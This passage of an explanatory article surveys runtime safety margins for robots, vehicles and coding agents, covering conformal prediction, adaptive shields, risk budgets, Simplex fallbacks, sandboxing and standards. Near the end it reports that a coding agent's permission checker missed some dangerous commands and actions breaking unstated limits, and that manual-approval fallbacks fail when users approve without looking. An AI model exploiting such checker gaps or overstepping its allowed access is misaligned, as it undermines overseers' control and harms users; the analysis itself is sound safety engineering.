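They then choose a target failure rate α, the share of new predictions whose error may exceed the margin. The margin is the *k*th smallest of the *n* past errors, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If α is 20%, *k* is 9 and the margin is 0.80 metres. If α is 10%, *k* is 10 and the margin is 1.40 metres. A robot that must stay half a metre from people would then plan to stay 1.90 metres from each predicted position.

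If the new error arises under the same conditions as the ten old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. It is the largest one time in 11, so the margin of 1.40 metres covers it about 91% of the time. For 95% coverage, the formula sets the margin at the 11th smallest of the ten old errors. There is no 11th error, so the margin would have to be unlimited. The engineers would need at least 19 past errors for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

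The guarantee is an average over similar cases, so it doesn't show that the robot is safe in any particular one. Suppose nine in ten pedestrians are adults who walk steadily, and the margin covers 97% of the predictions for them. It could cover only 27% of the predictions for the remaining tenth, who are children, and still cover 90% overall. The guarantee also averages over the different sets of past errors the engineers could have collected. If they set the margin from only ten errors, there is about a one in nine chance that it will cover less than 80% of new cases, even though the target was 90%.

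The proof also requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. If the engineers collected the errors in summer and the robot now works on icy pavements, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Adjusting the margin after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the requirement that conditions stay the same. Their method replaces the fixed α with a working value αₜ and updates it after every prediction:

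αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets how quickly the method reacts. In the table, the robot's target α is 0.2 and its γ is 0.1. A real system would add each new error to its record, but here the record keeps the same ten errors to simplify the arithmetic.

| Step | αₜ | Margin | Actual error | Within margin? | Next αₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
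| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 m | 0.50 m | Yes | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.80 m | 1.20 m | No | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.40 m | 1.60 m | No | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.06 | Unlimited | 1.10 m | Yes | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.08 | Unlimited | 0.90 m | Yes | 0.10 |

The margin widens at step 3, after the pedestrian was 1.20 metres from the predicted position at step 2. The method therefore limits how long a run of errors lasts but can't prevent the first one, which could be enough for the robot to hit someone.

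The margin also shrinks when nothing goes wrong. Each prediction within the margin raises αₜ by 0.02, so after 20 in a row αₜ would rise from 0.20 to 0.60 and the margin would fall to 0.35 metres. The method aims for a 20% failure rate, so it keeps reducing the margin until failures occur. A period without failures can therefore leave the robot with very little margin when conditions suddenly change.

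Gibbs and Candès prove that the average failure rate approaches the target for any data. If the target and the starting value are both 10% and γ is 0.005, the value they used in their experiments, the gap after *T* predictions is at most 181/*T*. After 1,000 predictions, the failure rate could still be as high as 28%, and it takes 18,100 predictions to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target. The method did much better than this worst case when predicting how much share prices would fluctuate. Its coverage stayed close to 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed version failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

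*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the original because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The difference is large for safety, because a margin that was unlimited for nine predictions out of ten and zero for the tenth would meet a 10% error target.

### Planning a path among moving people

A planner can use conformal margins by keeping a vehicle outside a circle around each predicted position. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022), a simulated car predicts where pedestrians will walk over the next five seconds and plans a route around the circles. It follows the route for half a second and then plans again.

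An error at any step could cause a collision, so the group divides the permitted failure probability among the steps. With a 5% limit over 30 steps, each step gets about 0.17%. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are related.

In 100 drives through a CARLA intersection with four pedestrians, the car broke the required safety distance once. This is consistent with the 5% limit, but 100 drives are too few to rule out a true rate of about 5%. The group also made practical changes that weaken the guarantee. Because calibration data were limited, the group divided the 5% by 30 rather than by the 60 steps in each drive, which raises the limit for a whole drive to 10%. For each prediction length, the planner used the smallest margin calculated at any point in the drive. It could also relax the distance requirement when no route met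 it.

The proof assumes that the car's movements don't affect the pedestrians. Lindemann and colleagues consider this approximately true when the car drives conservatively. It becomes less true as the car drives closer to people, which an adaptive margin would let it do.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022), Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues used the adaptive method to steer a simulated drone away from a flying frisbee. They capped the margin at the largest physically possible error, since a frisbee can accelerate only by a limited amount in one step. The table shows their results over 1,000 simulations per method, with a target failure rate of 2.5%.

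| Method | Runs in which the planner could find a path | Frisbee avoided in those runs | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| Earlier method based on resampled errors | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Standard filter that assumes bell-shaped errors | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |

The adaptive drone passed much closer to the frisbee, which shows that the method avoids unnecessary distance. But in about one run in six, its planner couldn't find a path that met its requirements, often because the margin had suddenly changed size. The safety proof assumes that the planner always finds a path. The standard filter looks safer here, because with it the planner nearly always found a path, and the drone never hit the frisbee when it did. Dixit and colleagues suggest adding a backup controller for cases where the planner finds no path.

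### A shield for unfamiliar dynamics

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses these margins to build shields while an agent is running. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to robots that receive no signal when their friction, mass or gravity changes between episodes.

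The shield infers the new dynamics from the robot's recent movements. When an obstacle is near, it samples several actions and predicts where each would lead. It then subtracts the conformal margin twice from each predicted clearance, once for the robot's position and once for the obstacle's. It picks from the actions that still have enough clearance, or, if none do, takes the action with the most clearance.

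The group's theorem states that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the target failure rate of the predictions and ε is the share of steps on which no action passes the check. The group set δ to 2%. If a safe action is always available, the limit is 2%, but if none is available on 10% of steps, the limit rises to 11.8%.

The theorem also assumes that the margin covers the prediction error with at least 98% probability at each step, but adaptive conformal prediction guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. The shield also applies no conformal margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it is still collecting errors and has the least information about the new dynamics.

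Kwon and colleagues report consistent reductions in violations, but their detailed results are mixed. They added the shield and a training method that discourages harmful actions to a learning algorithm, then compared it with the algorithm alone. They tested eight simulated tasks, such as reaching a target among hazards, with 5, 10, 20 or 50 sampled actions. Violations fell in 19 of the 32 comparisons. With 50 actions, they fell in seven of the eight tasks, but the reward fell in six. In the eighth, driving a car to a goal, violations rose from 2.23% to 2.65% of steps. Each result averages only three training runs, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

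When the group moved friction, mass and gravity outside the range used in training and added more obstacles, the combined method kept violations fairly low with little loss of reward. Most of the other methods did worse on either violations or reward. This is encouraging evidence that the shield can adapt, although all the tests were simulations.

### When a smaller margin changes how people move

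The newest work addresses the assumption that other people ignore the vehicle. If a car passes closer to pedestrians because they have been predictable, they may step back or hesitate, and past prediction errors would no longer be a reliable guide to their behavior. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) presents a method that repeatedly updates the controller as the other agents respond to it. In simulations with two or three agents, this raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods.

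Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, prove a safety guarantee for this situation. The vehicle starts with a margin *r* that is wide enough to be safe and keeps it for a whole episode, which consists of many runs. The group then calculates the conformal margin *q* from the errors in those runs. The next margin is

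(*q* + κ*r*)/(1 + κ) if *q* is no larger than *r*

(*q* − κ*r*)/(1 − κ) if *q* is larger than *r*

where κ, a number below 1, measures how strongly a change in the margin affects other people's movements. In a test with drones, κ was 0.6, the first margin was 8 metres, and the recorded errors suggested a margin of about 1.31. A simple recalibration would have cut the margin to 1.31 immediately. This rule reduced it to 3.82, and then to about 1 metre over the next few episodes. It reacts more strongly in the other direction: if the margin were 1 metre and the errors suggested 1.2, it would widen to 1.5.

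The method also allows for unlucky samples. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most 10%, the method targets a failure rate of 6.1% with 1,000 recorded runs and 1.3% with 200.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the simpler methods were supposed to cover the pedestrian's path 90% of the time, but their coverage fell to nearly zero. One of them recovered once its margin settled. The new method maintained its coverage while reducing the margin. Poor coverage doesn't necessarily mean collisions, because the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car. In the drone test, all the methods avoided every collision because the other drones had learned to keep clear.

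The guarantee depends on κ, a limit that someone has to set on how strongly people react to the car. A crowd leaving a stadium may react very differently from commuters. The group can estimate κ from data, but if the estimate is too low, the margin would shrink too fast.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes that the vehicle doesn't cause. The system measures current conditions, such as how fast others are moving sideways, and generates artificial prediction errors to match. It then adds an allowance for the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones. If each real error could be up to 0.3 metres larger, a margin of 1.40 metres would become 1.70 metres.

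This kept coverage at or above 90% in ten simulated environments, including five that the error generator had not seen in training. Without the allowance, even artificial errors matched to the conditions sometimes led to violations. But the group acknowledges that the size of the shift can't be known without some prior knowledge, so they estimate it from test data, or from similar conditions if they have no test data. Generating enough errors also took up to half a second per decision, which would be too slow for a car that has to replan several times a second.

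### A floor that the estimate cannot move

All these methods assume something about future errors. Kwon and colleagues recommend treating their shield as one layer of protection among several, and warn that people may trust its guarantees outside the conditions it was designed for. A fixed floor requires less trust, because even the worst estimate can't reduce the margin below it.

The floor removes some of the benefit when the estimator is good. In the earlier example with 100,000 cases, a car does 0.2 units of harm each time it keeps the long gap, and shortening the gap adds 100 units of harm in a dangerous case. If a floor stops the gap from shrinking more than halfway, shortening it adds only 30 units in a dangerous case but saves only 0.1 in a harmless one. The table compares the adaptive gap with a fixed one.

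| Estimator's miss rate | No floor | With floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,800 units less harm | 6,400 units less |
| 30% | 11,100 units more harm | 400 units less |

With these invented figures, the floor reduces the benefit by about a quarter if the miss rate is 10%, as the designers expected. If the miss rate turns out to be three times as high, the floor prevents a large loss. That makes the floor worthwhile when engineers aren't sure how accurate the estimator will be on the road.

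A floor on the safety margin protects only against the errors its designers allowed for. If a faulty camera makes the risk estimate wrong, the floor still depends on working brakes and a correct distance measurement. In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' test, the drones' floor was 9 centimetres beyond the collision distance, but their margins settled at about a metre, so the test doesn't show how well the floor would protect them.

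Designers can also keep the full fixed margin as the minimum and let a live estimate only increase it, as ReSonAte does. If the estimate misses a danger, the car still keeps the fixed margin. This approach gains no speed or road space, and it relies on the assumptions that slowing down is safe and that drivers won't pay less attention because they expect a warning. It is the easiest use of a live estimate to justify where the fixed margin is already adequate and sacrifices little speed or road space.

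### A budget for total risk

A floor limits the harm from each decision but not the number of decisions, so a risk budget is needed to limit the total risk. Suppose an operator accepts a 1% chance per month of a serious accident caused by relaxing margins. Each time the system relaxes a margin, it subtracts the estimated added risk from the budget, and when the budget runs out, it returns to the fixed margin. If each relaxation adds an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000, the system can relax margins 1,000 times a month.

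Lindemann and colleagues use a simple budget that divides 5% equally among 30 steps. A budget that the system can divide unevenly is more useful, because the system can save the risk for decisions where relaxing the margin helps most. But the system may also use up the whole budget on minor conveniences early in the month.

The budget should count the full risk of each decision at the time the system takes it. In the example with two rooms, where a coin toss decides which dangerous button an agent can reach, pressing either button would count as a 100% risk, so a 50% budget blocks both. This avoids the error of a shield that gives each room the same allowance after the toss. However, it also blocks an agent that would press only one of the buttons, even though that agent's total risk is within the limit.

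Operators also have to divide the total allowed risk among conditions. Denney and Pai start from a target of at most one runway overrun per million taxi operations. If a tenth of the operations take place in poor visibility, they set the target for those at one in 100,000. Overruns at that rate would use up the whole allowance, leaving nothing for the other nine-tenths of operations. If ten equally common conditions each had that target, the total could be ten times the limit.

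A risk budget prevents small risks from adding up unnoticed, but it assumes that the estimates are right. If the true risk is three times the estimate, the system takes three times as much risk as intended. Designers can reduce this problem by setting a minimum risk to count against the budget for each relaxed decision. If the minimum is 1 in 100,000 and the monthly budget is 1 in 100, the system can make no more than 1,000 such decisions a month, even if it estimates the risk of each at one in a billion.

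Some evidence suggests that budgets make agents cautious. Kwon and colleagues tested a method called Saute, in which an agent can observe how much of its safety budget is left. Saute agents had few violations under unfamiliar conditions but earned less reward than most of the alternatives. All the agents tested had a cost limit of zero, so the result doesn't show how well an agent would use a larger budget.

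### A simple controller that takes over

The *Simplex architecture*, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues in the 1990s, combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A switch hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. The safety argument relies on the switch and the simple controller, so the complex controller may be a neural network that nobody can verify.

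Suppose a warehouse robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s, and its backup controller can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 1 metre to stop. If the switch checks the distance ten times a second, the robot travels 0.2 metres between checks, so the switch must hand control to the backup at the first check that finds the wall 1.2 metres away or less. Errors the complex controller makes before that point can't cause a collision with the wall.

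The calculation depends on the brakes, so if oil on the floor halves the braking, the robot hits the wall at 1.3 m/s or more. Simplex therefore protects against a bad decision by the complex controller, but not against a wrong model of the robot or a faulty distance sensor. Simplex also needs a safe state to move to, which is easy to find for a warehouse robot and much harder for a car in fast traffic. Engineers have to build and verify a second controller, and a switch set cautiously will interrupt the complex controller more often than necessary.

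A backup is useful because the planner may find no acceptable path, as happened in about one run in six with Dixit and colleagues' drone. The handover must also come early enough for the backup to work. Uber's test car in Tempe reacted too late to avoid the collision.

After repeated blocks, Claude Code falls back to manual approval, which fails if the user approves without looking. Stopping is a more reliable fallback for an unattended coding agent.

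### Isolation and undo for software agents

For a coding agent, the closest equivalent of a minimum distance is a limit on what it can reach. A sandbox can give the agent a copy of the project, withhold passwords for production systems, and allow access only to listed websites. If the permission checker wrongly approves a command that deletes everything, the agent deletes only the copy.

A sandbox can limit damage even when the checker misjudges what the user wants. Claude Code's checker missed 11% of plainly dangerous commands and 54% of actions that broke unstated limits. If a sandbox contained nine in ten of the missed actions in each group, 1.1% of the dangerous commands and 5.4% of the limit-breaking actions would do lasting damage. It would probably contain a smaller share of the second group, because many of those actions involved shared files or jobs that the agent needed access to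 for its task.

The main drawback of isolating an agent in a sandbox is that it can't finish some work there. Someone has to move the results out, and if nobody checks them, a harmful change can get out too. Isolation also assumes that the sandbox has no gaps, which becomes harder to rely on as agents get better at finding software flaws.

Where an agent needs wider access, designers can make its actions reversible. A system might keep deleted files for 30 days or take a snapshot of a database before each change. This protects against mistakes that somebody notices in time. The saved copies take up storage, and restoring an old snapshot may discard other people's later work. They also can't undo a password leak or a completed payment, so those actions need a delay or a strict limit, such as a maximum payment that stays the same whatever the risk estimate.

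### What standards and rules require

Standards for autonomous products mostly cover how a developer justifies its safety claims, and leave the choice of runtime method open. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. It also calls for the developer to track safety indicators after release and respond when they contradict the argument. A developer could include an adaptive margin in the safety case, but would have to justify the estimator and its assumptions. The standard doesn't set an accident rate or miss rate that the estimator must meet.

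ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that road vehicles cause without any component breaking, such as when software misclassifies a pedestrian. It requires manufacturers to look for conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the resulting risk, and keep watching for unknown conditions after the vehicle is on the road. This addresses the main weakness of a live estimate, but a manufacturer can follow the process and still have an estimator that fails in conditions nobody thought of.

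The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 with most of its rules due to apply from January 2027, comes closest to requiring a fixed floor. For machines whose behaviour evolves or that work with some autonomy, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This appears to allow a margin that varies within limits the manufacturer has assessed, but not one that a machine could learn to reduce without limit. The regulation covers factory robots, but not ordinary cars or coding agents that only edit software.

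Specialists have also debated whether a system should set its own safety requirements. DATE's *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, the programme of a 2023 conference session, asks whether algorithms should determine integrity levels, like those in Trapp's cruise-control example, at runtime. The organisers point out that such a system would have to judge which risks are acceptable, which is a moral decision. They also point out that standards define risk differently, some as the probability of harm combined with its severity and others as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under the second definition, a system could count a late delivery as a risk alongside an injury, so its designers need to settle the definition before they let it relax safety margins.
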